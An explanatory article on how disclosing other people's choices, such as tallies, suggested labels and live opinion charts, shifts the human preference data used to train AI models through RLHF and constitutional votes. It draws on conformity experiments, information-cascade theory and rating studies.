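# How being told what others chose changes the human preferences used to train AI

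## What respondents can be told, and how their answers reach an AI system

Companies that build AI chatbots ask people to judge what the chatbots write, then use the judgements to train later versions or to draft the rules those versions follow. Collecting these judgements is called preference elicitation. People compare, rate or vote, and their answers can serve as a record of what they want. Respondents may answer without seeing anyone else's choice, or they may first learn what others chose, which can change their answers.

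An annotator is a person whom a company pays to label or compare texts. For example, she might see a user's question about a sore knee and two replies from a chatbot. Reply A is short and tells the user to see a doctor, while reply B is longer and describes some exercises. She finds B more useful and clicks on it. This is a blind answer, because she hasn't seen anyone else's choice. If the same screen also said that 70% of other annotators chose reply A, she might reread both replies and click on A instead.

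The dataset records only that this annotator preferred A to B. She may have noticed on a second reading that one of the exercises could make the injury worse. She may have noticed nothing new, but assumed that so many people must have had a reason. Or she may still prefer B but not want to disagree with the others. Researchers use "conformity" for any shift towards the answers a person has seen, so the term doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

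### Forms of disclosure

Peer information is anything a respondent learns about how other people answered, from one person's choice to the percentage who chose an option. Respondents may also see suggestions and pre-selected answers, often from a model or the study's organisers. This section includes them because respondents can easily read them as the expected answer.

| What the respondent sees | What it tells them | Where it occurs |
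|---|---|---|
| One peer's answer | What one other person chose, with no sign of how typical that person is | Checking a colleague's labels; experiments in which people answer aloud in turn |
| A vote count or percentage | How popular each option is, without the reasons | Online polls and rating sites |
| A group chart | Which clusters of opinion exist, and which one is nearest to the respondent | Public consultations on Polis, an online voting platform |
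| A suggested label | What a model, an expert or an organiser proposes | Labelling tools that offer a machine's answer for a person to accept or correct |
| A pre-filled default | Which answer will stand if the respondent does nothing | Forms and labelling tools with one option already selected |
| Other people's reasons | Why someone chose an answer, and perhaps a fact the respondent lacked | Citizens' juries, discussion groups, comment threads |

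The amount of information respondents get about others' choices varies. A percentage gives them a single number, while Polis participants see a dot for their own position move after each vote and drift into one of the groups, as Hypha's *Listening at Scale with Polis* describes. A default can be recorded as an answer even if the respondent does nothing, which makes it hard to tell agreement from inattention.

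An elicitation can also withhold peer information but give participants other cues. In *CoVal*, a project at OpenAI, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,000 people to rank four chatbot replies to each of a series of prompts. For each prompt, participants then rated six ready-made criteria for a good reply on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own. Nobody saw the criteria that other participants had written, but the six supplied criteria still showed people what sort of consideration the organisers had in mind.

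### From a click to a model's behaviour

Comparisons like the annotator's mostly reach a model through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic steps. Developers start with a language model that can follow instructions. They collect human comparisons of its replies and train a second model, the reward model, to predict which of two replies people prefer. Then they train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly.

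The reward model gives every reply a single number. The usual rule for turning two such numbers into a prediction about a choice is the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

Here rA and rB are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores give a probability of 0.5. If A scores 2.00 and B scores 1.15, the gap is 0.85, exp(−0.85) is about 0.43, and the formula gives 1/1.43, or about 0.70. Adding ten points to both scores does not change the probability, because the formula uses only the gap between them.

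Training uses the formula in reverse to estimate scores from annotators' clicks. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the reply the annotator chose. With a gap of 0.85, the penalty is about 0.36 when an annotator picks A and 1.21 when an annotator picks B. If 70 in 100 annotators pick A, a gap of about 0.85 minimizes the total penalty.

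Suppose annotators who answer blind split evenly between the two knee replies, and that seeing a percentage on the screen moves 20 in every 100 of them from B to A. The best-fitting gap then goes from zero to 0.85. A real reward model fits many comparisons at once, so no single pair determines its own gap, but the switched answers still push the gap in A's favor. Annotators often answer on a scale that runs from "much better" to "slightly better", but Lambert notes that developers have commonly reduced such answers to a plain choice before training, which gives a reluctant switch to A the same weight as a confident one.

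At this stage of training, developers now use worked examples and tasks with answers that a computer can check alongside RLHF, and AI models supply much of the feedback that people once gave. Lambert writes that preference training mainly affects style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify. He describes the interface for collecting those preferences as still "more of an art than a science", because researchers have not closely studied the effects of small changes to it.

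Votes can also reach a model through its constitution, a written set of principles that a developer uses to train the model or to specify how it behaves. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) carried out the whole process. They asked 1,002 US adults to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave, and participants could add statements for others to vote on. After moderation, 275 statements remained. Software sorted the voters into two opinion groups, and the researchers ranked each statement by its group-aware consensus, which is the estimated probability that a member of one group agrees with it multiplied by the same probability for the other group. They took statements from the top of the ranking until they had 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's existing constitution contained.

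That put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement with 90% agreement in one group would fail with 80% in the other (0.72) but pass with 81% (0.729). The researchers then reworded the winning statements as instructions. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". During training, an AI model used these instructions to judge pairs of replies, a job that human annotators do in RLHF.

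A shifted answer therefore affects the AI system differently on each route. In RLHF, it changes the scores slightly. In a constitutional vote, most shifts have no effect because most statements are far from the cut-off. Near the cut-off, however, a small shift can determine whether a principle is included, and an included principle affects every conversation to which it applies.

Developers sometimes give votes a less direct role. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), researchers collected rankings and written justifications from about 1,000 people in 19 countries and turned them into proposed changes to the Model Spec, the company's published rules for model behaviour. Internal reviewers adopted some proposals and deferred or rejected others. Developers can also draft such documents without public input. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which now shapes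 Anthropic's chatbot, lists Anthropic staff, several Claude models and other contributors as its writers.

### Why people follow others

*A Study of Normative and Informational Social Influences upon Individual Judgment* (Deutsch and Gerard, 1955) is the source of the standard distinction between two kinds of social influence. Under informational influence, a person accepts what others say "as evidence about reality", while under normative influence, a person conforms to what others expect, for instance to fit in or to avoid ridicule. The two usually occur together, and Deutsch and Gerard tried to separate them in their experiment.

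Deutsch and Gerard asked students at New York University which of three lines matched a given line in length, an easy task. Each student first learned the answers of three supposed fellow students, who agreed on a plainly wrong answer in 24 of 36 trials. Students who sat face to face with the others repeated the wrong answer 7.08 times on average. Students who sat behind partitions, pressed buttons and saw the others' answers only as lights on a panel repeated it 5.92 times. Some of them had not understood that their answers were anonymous, so the true figure may be lower, but Deutsch and Gerard reasonably concluded that the remaining errors came largely from students treating the others' answers as evidence about the lines. In another version, the experimenters promised theatre tickets to the groups with the fewest errors. This gave the students a team to belong to and a reason to be accurate,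 and the average rose to 12.47.

Errors fell to just 1.37 when students behind partitions wrote down their own answer before seeing anyone else's. When they wrote on an erasable pad, which left no trace of the first answer, the figure was 3.90. Deutsch and Gerard explain this as one normative pressure working against another, because people feel bound to stand by what they have put on paper. In preference elicitation, this commitment can protect a respondent's first answer from group pressure, but it may also lead them to resist a good reason to change it.

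A person who gives the group's answer may still privately disagree with it, which is called public compliance, or may have come to believe it, which is called private acceptance. The textbook chapter *Influencing and Conforming* treats private acceptance as the normal result of informational influence. An annotator alone at a screen has no audience to please, but if her employer checks her labels against the majority's, she has a reason to choose the answer a displayed percentage favors even when she thinks it is wrong.

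Applying the line experiment to chatbot replies takes some care, because lines have a correct length. A comparison between two replies mixes matters of fact, such as whether an exercise is safe, with matters of taste, such as whether the tone is too brisk. Other people's choices can be good evidence about the exercise's safety, but they mostly show the annotator what tone other people like.

### Preferences made at the moment of asking

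An annotator may often have no existing preference for the percentage to change, although the discussion so far has assumed that she does. *The Construction of Preference* (Slovic, 1995) reviews experiments suggesting that people frequently build a preference while they answer, from whatever considerations the question brings to mind.

In one of the experiments, on the floor of a Las Vegas casino, participants chose between two bets. The safer one offered 11 chances in 12 of winning 12 chips, and 1 in 12 of losing 24. The riskier one offered 2 chances in 12 of winning 79 chips, and 10 in 12 of losing 5. Both are worth nine chips on average. The same people later named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win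 and adjust downwards imprecisely, while people choosing between bets pay attention to the odds.

Two economists, David Grether and Charles Plott, tried to discredit this finding but reproduced it. Later experimenters eliminated such reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Annotation offers little of this, because nobody can tell annotators that their preferences lost money.

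If a respondent forms her preference on the spot, she can draw on the information that 70% chose A, which takes far less effort to use than two long replies. Her instructions may not rule this out, since *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that many annotation protocols underspecify the criteria for judging. Such answers are not very consistent even without peer information. When ten participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) repeated 75 comparisons after three days, they favoured the same reply 68% of the time.

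Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, accept that people probably hold stable preferences where one reply is clearly better. They see the problem in ambiguous or value-laden judgements, such as whether a reply is harmful or politically neutral. They also distinguish constructed preferences from non-attitudes, which are answers people give to be cooperative when they have no view. When respondents have no view to distort, peer information can still make their answers agree, and anyone who reads the data afterwards is likely to mistake that agreement for a shared preference.

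### When a changed answer is the better record

If people construct their preferences as they answer, a shift prompted by no new facts or reasons is not necessarily an error, as it would be if they had arrived with settled preferences. Slovic cites a proposal that people who design surveys of value should see themselves as architects helping to build a defensible answer, rather than archaeologists uncovering one. Designers are still responsible for what they give respondents to build with. The question is when a shifted answer is a better record of what someone wants and when it is a worse one.

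Two versions of the knee example are fairly easy to judge. If the annotator reread the text because of the percentage and found a dangerous exercise, her second answer is better. She can explain why she changed her mind, and she would presumably stand by her new answer once the percentage was off the screen. If she still prefers B but clicks on A to avoid standing out, her second answer is worse.

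The hard case is when she trusts the majority without checking. She may sincerely believe that A is better, and she is right if the majority did spot the bad exercise. But her click reflects what she thinks other people know, so a developer who treats it as another independent judgement counts the majority's judgement twice. In models of herding, many people in a row do this, and agreement grows even though no more people have examined the replies.

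People who run elicitations have no single policy on what to tell respondents. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a dataset whose 3,603 annotators were told to give their individual opinion and to avoid the influence of social media trends and news articles. OpenAI, by contrast, listed participants' need for more context and more time to deliberate among the limitations of its own survey. The Computational Democracy Project's *Configuration Scenarios* advises organisers using Polis to switch off its live opinion chart if they worry that real-time results will affect votes, but says they might leave it on for a contentious issue. Seeing the chart may steer participants towards consensus, which the project calls an untested hypothesis.

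## Theory of how others' answers change individual answers and group results

Organisers who disagree about showing a live chart are partly disagreeing about how much seeing others' answers changes one respondent's answer, and what happens to the group's result when many respondents change theirs. Researchers have modelled both, mostly for questions with a correct answer, such as the distance between two cities, and only some of the results carry over to preferences.

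### The weight on social information

Psychologists usually measure one person's movement on a numerical scale. They ask for a first answer, show the respondent someone else's, and ask again. The weight on social information, w, is the share of the distance that the respondent travels:

w = (final answer − first answer) / (shown answer − first answer)

Suppose an annotator gives a chatbot's reply 60 points out of 100, learns that another annotator gave it 80, and changes her rating to 68. She has moved 8 of the 20 points between the two ratings, so the weight she gave the other rating, w, is 0.4. A weight of 0 would mean she ignored the other rating, and a weight of 1 would mean she adopted it.

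On a factual question, the best weight to give the shown answer depends on how reliable each answer is. If two people are equally good at guessing and make unrelated errors, the best weight is 0.5, because averaging their guesses cancels some of the error. If the shown answer is the average of n such people's guesses, the respondent should count her own guess as one among n + 1, so the best weight is n/(n + 1). With nine other people, that is 0.9.

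In experiments, people give others less weight than this. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 datasets from 17,296 participants and found an average weight of 0.39. The average rose to 0.48 when experimenters described the adviser in a way that suggested good advice, such as calling them an expert. The true average may be a little lower, because there are signs of publication bias and because researchers usually record a move away from the advice as zero.

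Not knowing how good advice is can't fully explain why people underweight it. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) asked 89 people to judge which way a cloud of dots was moving. Participants received advice from seven artificial advisers that differed in accuracy and confidence, and the researchers calculated the best possible use of the advice on each trial. Participants adjusted to the adviser but gave too much weight to their own judgement. They still did so in a second experiment, in which the researchers told them how well they and the adviser had performed.

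### Facts, shared tastes and personal wants

Other people's answers can also help with matters of taste, because people don't always know in advance what they will like. Suppose someone is guessing how much she will enjoy a film, and she learns the average rating from a large crowd. Her own guess is typically off by s points, and one person's enjoyment typically differs from the crowd's average by t points. If both follow a bell curve, the best weight on the crowd's average is:

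w = s² / (s² + t²)

If her guesses are off by 20 points and tastes differ by 10, the best weight is 0.8. If her guesses are off by 10 and tastes differ by 20, it is 0.2. On a factual question, the correct number is the same for everyone, so t is zero and the best weight on a large, unbiased crowd is 1. For a purely personal want that the respondent knows well, s is close to zero, and so is the weight.

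Müller-Trede and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of Crowds in Matters of Taste* (2018), argue that the benefit of consulting a crowd depends on how well a person can discriminate between options, how diverse the crowd is and how similar it is to that person. Analytis, Barkoczi and Herzog, in *Social learning strategies for matters of taste* (2017), ran simulations using 14,000 people's ratings of 100 jokes. Someone with little experience of the jokes did best by choosing the crowd's favourite, even though tastes differed. Someone with more experience could do better by relying mostly on people whose past ratings resembled their own. For people with unusual tastes, the crowd's average was typically uninformative.

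*Receiving advice on matters of taste* (Yaniv, Choshen-Hillel and Milyavsky, 2011) reports four studies of musical choices in which people with discriminating taste sought advice from someone similar to themselves rather than the majority's opinion. People with less discriminating taste did so less. An annotator who is shown only a percentage can't seek out similar people's opinions, because she can't tell which of the other annotators share her tastes. A chart of opinion groups, like the one in Polis, comes closer to making this possible.

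It is less clear how much weight people give to others' answers when the question is about their own wants. Bailey and colleagues found that when the adviser was described neutrally, people gave advice an average weight of 0.35 on objective questions and 0.55 on subjective or uncertain ones. This difference may not mean that preferences are easier to move than factual beliefs, because the second category includes forecasts of share prices, which eventually have a correct value, as well as ratings of services. They also cite an experiment in which people took more advice on a hard factual estimate than on a matter of personal taste.

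Even when a respondent is right to follow the crowd, the person collecting the answers may learn less. Her revised guess about the film is probably closer to what she will feel, but it adds less information to the crowd's ratings. Economists call this an information externality because each person tries to improve her own answer without considering what later people could have learned from it.

### Information cascades

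The best-known model of this problem dates from 1992, when Abhijit Banerjee published one version and Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published another. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviews the research that followed. An information cascade begins when a person's rational choice does not depend on her own evidence.

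In the simplest version, people choose one after another between A and B. One option is better, and at the start each is equally likely to be that one. Everyone receives a private signal, a piece of evidence that nobody else sees. Here the signal is right two times in three. Each person sees the earlier choices but not the signals behind them, and wants only to choose correctly. With the two replies about a sore knee, annotators might be choosing the one that gives safer medical advice, and each annotator's signal might be the impression they form while reading.

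1. The first person has only her signal, so she follows it. Say that it favours A and she chooses A. Everyone after her can work out what her signal was.
2. If the second person's signal also favours A, he chooses A. If it favours B, the two signals cancel out and he has no reason to prefer either option. Assume that people follow their own signal when this happens. His choice then reveals his signal too.
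3. Suppose both of them chose A. Each signal for A doubles the odds that A is better, so the third person starts with odds of 4 to 1. If her own signal favours B, it halves the odds to 2 to 1. A is still the better bet, so she chooses A whatever her signal.
4. The fourth person knows that the third would have chosen A in any case, so he learns nothing from her choice. He faces the same odds of 4 to 1 and also chooses A, as does everyone after him.

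After 100 people, a live vote count would show 100 to 0, although only two people's evidence went into it.

The cascade can also settle on the wrong option. The first two signals are both right with probability 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/9. In the remaining 4/9 of cases they disagree and cancel out, which puts the third and fourth people in the same position as the first two. The first pair to agree therefore decides the outcome for everyone, and the chance that this pair is wrong is:

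(1/9) / (1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5

The chance that the first five pairs all disagree is (4/9)⁵, or less than 2%, so by the eleventh person a pair has nearly always agreed and started a cascade.

A 1 in 5 chance of error is better than the 1 in 3 that each person would face alone. It is much worse than the group could achieve by pooling its evidence, because a majority of 100 independent signals would be wrong less than once in 1,000 times. Small changes to the rules also matter:

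| What people see and do | Chance that later people choose wrongly |
|---|---|
| Each person chooses alone | 1 in 3 |
| They see earlier choices and toss a coin when the evidence is balanced | 2 in 7 |
| They see earlier choices and follow their own signal when the evidence is balanced | 1 in 5 |
| They see earlier choices and gain a little by agreeing with them | 1 in 3 |
| They see all 100 private signals | Less than 1 in 1,000 |

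Tossing a coin does harm because the second person may choose A even though his signal favoured B, and the third person can't tell when this has happened. The row on agreement is similar to the case of an annotator whose employer checks her labels against the majority's. When the evidence is balanced, even a tiny reward for agreeing leads the second person to copy the first. Everyone then follows the first person, whose single signal is wrong one time in three.

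A suggested answer can have a similar effect. In Bikhchandani and colleagues' review, people ignore their own signal as soon as they see public information even slightly more accurate than their own. Suppose a labelling tool suggests an answer that is right 70% of the time to annotators whose own signals are right 67% of the time. Each annotator does best by accepting the suggestion, so the group is wrong 3 times in 10, compared with 2 times in 10 for a cascade without the suggestion. For the same reason, judges of the Sanhedrin, the high court of ancient Israel, voted in reverse order of seniority so that the most respected judges could not sway the rest.

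Vives (2009), in *Information and Learning in Markets*, retells Banerjee's example of how lopsided the result can be. A hundred people choose in turn between two unknown restaurants, and everybody knows that restaurant A has a 51% chance of being the better one. Ninety-nine of them have private signals in favour of B, but the one person with a signal for A chooses first. The second person's signal cancels hers, so he chooses A because of its slight initial advantage, and the others follow. All 100 people end up at A, although nearly all the evidence favoured B.

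Cascades are also fragile because they rest on so little evidence. One new public signal in favour of B would cut the odds on A from 4:1 to 2:1. The next person whose own signal favoured B would then have evenly balanced evidence and choose B.

Whether a cascade forms also depends on the answers people can give. If they can report their exact degree of belief, others can usually infer something about the signal behind each answer, and no cascade forms. A slightly finer scale may not be enough. Bikhchandani and colleagues consider signals that are right 70% of the time and a penalty equal to the square of the error. If people can answer only 0 or 1, following the signal brings an average penalty of 0.3. If they can also answer 0.5, that answer brings a penalty of only 0.25, so the first person chooses it whatever her signal, and everyone after her does the same. A five-point scale does much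 better than a three-point one. An annotation form that offers "A", "B" and "about the same" is a three-point scale, but the result would apply to it only if annotators saw earlier answers and avoided large errors in the same way.

### How majorities grow

Cascades require people to answer in sequence. In many elicitations everyone could instead answer blind, see the tally and then reconsider. Becker, Guilbeault and Smith (2021), in *The Crowd Classification Problem*, model this process for questions with two options. People who hold the minority view switch with probability Fmin, and people who hold the majority view switch with probability Fmaj. If a share P of the group starts in the majority, its new share is:

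P + (1 − P) × Fmin − P × Fmaj

The majority grows whenever more people join it than leave it. If the fraction of the minority who switch sides each round (Fmin) and the fraction of the majority who do (Fmaj) stay the same over many rounds, the majority's share settles at Fmin/(Fmin + Fmaj).

To estimate these rates, Becker and colleagues asked 450 people whether a jar in a photograph held more or fewer than 350 sweets. Participants then saw the answers of ten simulated peers and could revise their own answer twice. When most of the peers disagreed with them, 30% of participants ended up switching, compared with 4% when most agreed.

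Suppose 100 people split 60 to 40 between two chatbot replies and then switch at those rates. On average, 12 of the 40 people in the minority and 2.4 of the 60 in the majority would switch. The majority would gain 9.6 people, making the split about 70 to 30. A reward model fitted to these answers would put the two scores more than 0.8 apart instead of 0.4. If people kept switching at the same rates, the split would approach 88 to 12.

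The 70/30 figure is probably too high for a 60/40 split, because the 30% rate averages across very different levels of disagreement. More than half of participants switched when nine of the ten peers disagreed with them, but fewer than a quarter switched in every other condition. Someone in a 40% minority would see about six people in ten disagreeing. A switching rate of 25% would give a result of about 68 to 32, and a lower rate would produce a smaller change.

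In the main experiment, 20 people in each of 60 real groups answered one factual question, such as whether a dessert contained more or fewer than 200 calories. They saw a list of the other members' answers with a tally, and had two chances to revise their own. The experimenters paid them for accuracy. In the 33 groups where most people were right at first, the share of correct answers rose by an average of 9.3 percentage points. In the 26 groups where most people were wrong at first, it fell by an average of 6.3 points. In one of these, the majority for the wrong answer grew from 53% to 74%.

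People who were right revised their answers less often (13%) than people who were wrong (21%). This difference wasn't enough to correct the groups that started with a wrong majority, because most of the people under pressure to switch in those groups were right. In the model, a minority can win only if its members have more influence per person than the majority's. They would need more than 1.5 times as much against a 60% majority, and more than four times as much against an 80% majority.

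All of these questions had correct answers. The sweets experiment therefore shows how often a tally leads people to change a factual guess when they are paid to be right. Annotators who compare the tone of two replies may switch at quite different rates.

### Numbers and votes

Seeing others' answers does less damage when the answers are numbers. Imagine that three people estimate a quantity as 40, 60 and 80, and that the true value is 70. Their average is 60, which is off by 10. If they see the average and all adopt it, the group's estimate is no worse than before, and neither is anyone's own answer. The person who said 40 was off by 30 and is now off by 10, while the other two were off by 10 and still are. A general identity lies behind this:

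squared error of the average = average squared error of individuals − variance of their answers

At first, the individuals' average squared error is 367 and the variance of their estimates is 267, so the squared error of the group's average is the difference, 100. After everyone adopts 60, the individuals' average squared error is 100 and the variance is 0, so the group's squared error is still 100. Group estimates can even improve, because accurate people tend to move less and so pull the average towards themselves. The Delphi method, in which experts revise their estimates after seeing a summary of the others', takes advantage of this.

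However, moving towards the average hides disagreement. If every respondent gives the average a weight of 0.4, the average stays the same but the spread of answers shrinks by 40%. This may not matter to a developer who wants one number, but one who wants to know whether the public contains distinct groups of opinion will see less division than there was.

In a yes-or-no vote, members of a group that is 60% in favour of a reply can't compromise on an answer in between. If they keep moving towards each other's answers, they end up unanimous.

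Asking people to exchange numerical estimates before they vote doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Becker and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people estimated the calories in a meal that contained 729. After people saw each other's figures, the average estimate became more accurate, rising from 435 to 466. But the share of people whose estimate was below 600 also rose, from 74% to 84%, because some people with higher estimates went below 600 as the group converged. If the group had voted on whether the meal contained fewer than 600 calories, a larger majority would have been wrong after the exchange than before it.

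In their model, the majority grows unless the cut-off for the vote lies between the group's original median and its final average. On average, this rule correctly predicted 76% to 84% of outcomes in each of three earlier sets of experiments. Annotation has a similar cut-off when developers reduce graded answers to a choice between A and B. An annotator who slightly preferred B needs to move only a little to be counted as choosing A.

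### What dependence costs

Large samples are useful because individual errors tend to cancel out, and they cancel less when respondents influence one another. Suppose there are n answers, each with variance v, and any two have a correlation of c. The variance of their average is (v/n) × (1 + (n − 1)c). The average of m independent answers would have a variance of v/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent answers:

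m = n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

With 100 answers and a correlation of 0.1 between them, the effective sample size is 100/10.9, or about 9 independent answers. Collecting more answers hardly helps, because 1,000 would be equivalent to 9.9 independent answers and no number would be equivalent to more than 10.

If 60 of 100 independent respondents choose reply A, the usual 95% margin of error is about 10 percentage points. If seeing others' choices leaves the 100 answers only as informative as nine independent ones, the margin is about 32 points, which is too wide to tell which reply most people prefer. An organiser who still assumes the answers are independent will report the 10-point margin.

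Answers are correlated in this sense when a chance event that changes one person's answer also changes other people's. People can agree without their answers being correlated. If 90 people in 100 prefer A and all of them answer blind, their answers are still independent. But suppose an organiser picks one earlier respondent at random and shows that person's answer to everyone else. If each person copies it with probability q and otherwise answers independently, the correlation between any two answers is q². When q is about 0.32, so that roughly a third of respondents copy the answer, the correlation is 0.1 and 100 answers are worth about nine independent ones.

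The organiser can't see this correlation in a single set of results, because a different stranger would have produced a different set. Estimating it requires several separate groups, each with its own starting point. The formula also covers only chance errors. If the screen always shows a majority for A, it pushes every group in the same direction, and adding respondents or groups would not remove the bias.

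### Questions without a correct answer

Neither the formula for dependence nor Becker and colleagues' switching model depends on there being a correct answer, so both can be applied to values as well as facts. In the model, whether the majority grows depends on the switching rates, so preferences would follow the same pattern if people in the minority switched more often than people in the majority. The model can't supply these rates, and Becker and colleagues took theirs from people counting sweets for money.

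Cascade theory is harder to apply to the preferences used to train AI because it requires a shared fact that everyone is trying to discover, such as which reply is safer. If each person only wants the tone she likes, other people's choices give her no information that would justify ignoring her own reaction. She might still follow the majority to fit in, or because she has no settled preference and uses the majority's choice to form one, but the 1 in 5 calculation would not describe her.

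Many comparisons between chatbot replies depend partly on a shared fact and partly on private preference. Goeree, Palfrey and Rogers, in *Social learning with private and common values* (2006), study people who face this kind of choice. Under fairly weak conditions, the sequence of choices always reveals the fact if the group is large enough. Private preferences help because some people care enough about their own taste to break with the majority, so choices continue to provide information. But beliefs can concentrate on the wrong answer for a long time, and a study that collects preferences from a few hundred respondents might end before the fact is revealed.

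For matters of taste, researchers often test how well they can predict a person's own evaluation rather than a correct answer. *Silence Routing* (Fujisaki and Yang, 2026) reanalysed data from 56 people who listened to 24 pieces of music. Participants rated how much they liked each piece, how much they thought people in general would like it, and how hard it was to decide on their own rating. Replacing some people's own ratings with their guesses about people in general improved predictions only when the analysis also left out ratings that people had found hard to make. A respondent who has seen what percentage of others chose an option may blend their own preference with what they think others want. The data set is small, but it illustrates why an organiser might ask about the two separately.

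Moral questions are more contested because people disagree about whether moral claims can be true. This matters when people vote on a principle for a constitution, such as whether an AI should be respectful. If moral claims can be true, other people's considered judgements may be evidence about them, and giving those judgements some weight could be reasonable. If not, a majority shows only what most people want. A developer who wants to measure public opinion doesn't have to settle this, because "60% of people support this principle when they answer blind, without seeing the tally" is a factual claim about people. If showing the tally raises that figure to 70%, the result overstates blind support by ten points, though it could still accurately measure what people say once they know what others think.

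## Experiments on ratings, political opinions and moral judgements

Experiments can measure whether that gap is ten points, two or none. The clearest ones show randomly chosen people what others chose, then compare their answers with those of people who saw nothing or something different. They cover news comments, artworks, policies and moral dilemmas. These subjects are closer than sweets in a jar to what AI developers ask about, but none of the experiments had people judge a chatbot's replies.

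### Asch's line judgements

In the 1950s the psychologist Solomon Asch devised the line-matching task that Deutsch and Gerard later adapted. Each participant answered aloud in a room where everyone else worked for Asch, and on some rounds the others all gave the same wrong answer. Franzen and Mader (2023), in *The power of social influence*, report that Asch's 123 participants repeated the wrong answer 36.8% of the time, and that the average across 44 close replications was 25%. *Manufacturing Pessimism* criticises the way textbooks often present this as a story about how readily people conform. It points out that about three quarters of participants conformed at least once, but that most of their answers were independent and some people never conformed.

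Franzen and Mader repeated the experiment in 2021 with 210 people at the University of Bern, seating each among five actors posing as participants. The real participants gave the wrong answer 33% of the time. The researchers paid half of them one Swiss franc for every correct answer, and that half was wrong 25% of the time. People still follow a unanimous group on an easy question, and some do so even when it loses them a small amount of money.

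### Ratings and matters of taste

The largest experiment on ratings took place on a news site similar to Reddit, where users comment on stories and vote one another's comments up or down. In *Social Influence Bias*, Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) randomly assigned 101,281 comments over five months to start with a fake upvote, a fake downvote or neither. Users viewed the comments more than 10 million times and rated them 308,515 times, according to UPI (2013). Random assignment was essential because a comment with a high score may simply be good, as Taylor (2013) explains in his summary of the work, *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*.

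The next person to see a comment with a false positive vote was 32% more likely to vote it up. This is a relative increase, so if 5 in 100 viewers would otherwise have voted the comment up, 6.6 in 100 would do so after the false vote. Later users added to the effect, and final scores were 25% higher on average than those of comments given no false vote. The average comment received only about three votes, so the gain must have been less than one vote per comment.

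MIT News reports that false negative votes attracted some further negative votes but also prompted other users to vote the comment up, and that these corrections outweighed the damage. Users did not correct false positive votes in the same way, according to a passage of the paper quoted in *Meta*, a forum post about the study. The sociologist Duncan Watts wondered whether the asymmetry was particular to this site, whose users may have been inclined to vote comments up anyway.

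The effect also varied by topic. Positive votes led to more positive votes on stories about politics, business, and culture and society, but not on stories about economics, IT, "fun" or general news. The experiment could not show why.

Users of the site were free not to vote, so a false vote could raise a score either by changing people's opinions or by getting more people to vote. Taylor reports signs of both. Manipulated comments attracted more votes, but the researchers found little evidence that they attracted a different type of voter, and the share of positive votes changed within groups of similar users. An annotator who must judge every pair of replies can't abstain, so only the change of opinion would apply to her. A public consultation is more like the news site if people can pass or leave.

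*Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes an earlier comparison of two platforms. Ratings followed regular patterns on the platform that hid previous ratings until after the user had voted. On the one that displayed them, opinions ended up either neutral or in an increasingly extreme consensus. This is weaker evidence because the two platforms may have differed in other ways.

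In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts studied the same process with an online music market, in which more than 14,000 people could listen to unfamiliar songs and download any they liked. Some of them could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. According to a summary by Urano, Marjieh and colleagues (2024) in *The Influence of Social Information and Presentation Interface on Aesthetic Evaluations*, the gap between the most and least popular songs was wider when people could see the counts, and wider still when the site sorted songs by popularity. Participants could only add to a song's count or leave it alone, so they could not correct an undeserved hit the way the news site's users corrected undeserved negative votes.

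Even so, the counts did not make mediocre songs popular. Gelastopoulos, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The marginal majority effect*, try to explain why an early lead sometimes lasts and sometimes disappears. They reanalysed three experiments, on political preferences, matters of fact and matters of taste, in which people chose between two options and could see which was more popular. Their explanation uses two numbers:

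- d is how much more often people choose the more appealing option than the other one when the two are equally popular.
- M is the jump in an option's chance of being chosen when its share of earlier choices moves from just under half to just over half.

Suppose that when the count is tied, people choose reply B 55% of the time and reply A 45% of the time, so d is 0.10. If M is 0.20, people choose A about 35% of the time when it is just behind and 55% when it is just ahead. Once A takes the lead, more than half of newcomers choose it, so it can stay ahead even though people like it less. If M is only 0.04, people choose A 47% of the time when it is just ahead, so its lead tends to shrink.

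In the reanalysed experiments, the less appealing option could hold a lasting majority whenever M was larger than d, and rarely otherwise. A live count is therefore most likely to produce a misleading winner when the options are close in appeal, which is also when an organiser most needs the votes to find out what people prefer.

Urano and colleagues at the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics and Princeton tested whether seeing other people's ratings changes the ratings people give. In their first experiment, 87 people in the UK gave 100 abstract paintings between one and five stars. About half of them saw the average rating from earlier participants, rounded to a whole star. When paintings appeared one at a time, the correlation between people's ratings and the earlier average was 0.31 among those who saw the average and 0.04 among those who didn't. When ten paintings appeared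 together, sorted by popularity for those who saw ratings, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.13.

The researchers estimated the weight on social information at 0.54 for one layout and 0.55 for the other. Both estimates are higher than the average of 0.39 that Bailey and colleagues found for advice, but less certain, because nobody rated a painting blind before seeing its average rating. The researchers had to use other people's blind ratings in place of the participant's own.

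At the end, they asked participants how often they had taken the earlier ratings into account. Across this experiment and a second one with two more layouts, 39 of 82 people said "not at all", yet their ratings followed the average about as closely as everyone else's. Organisers therefore can't rely on respondents to report whether peer information affected their answers.

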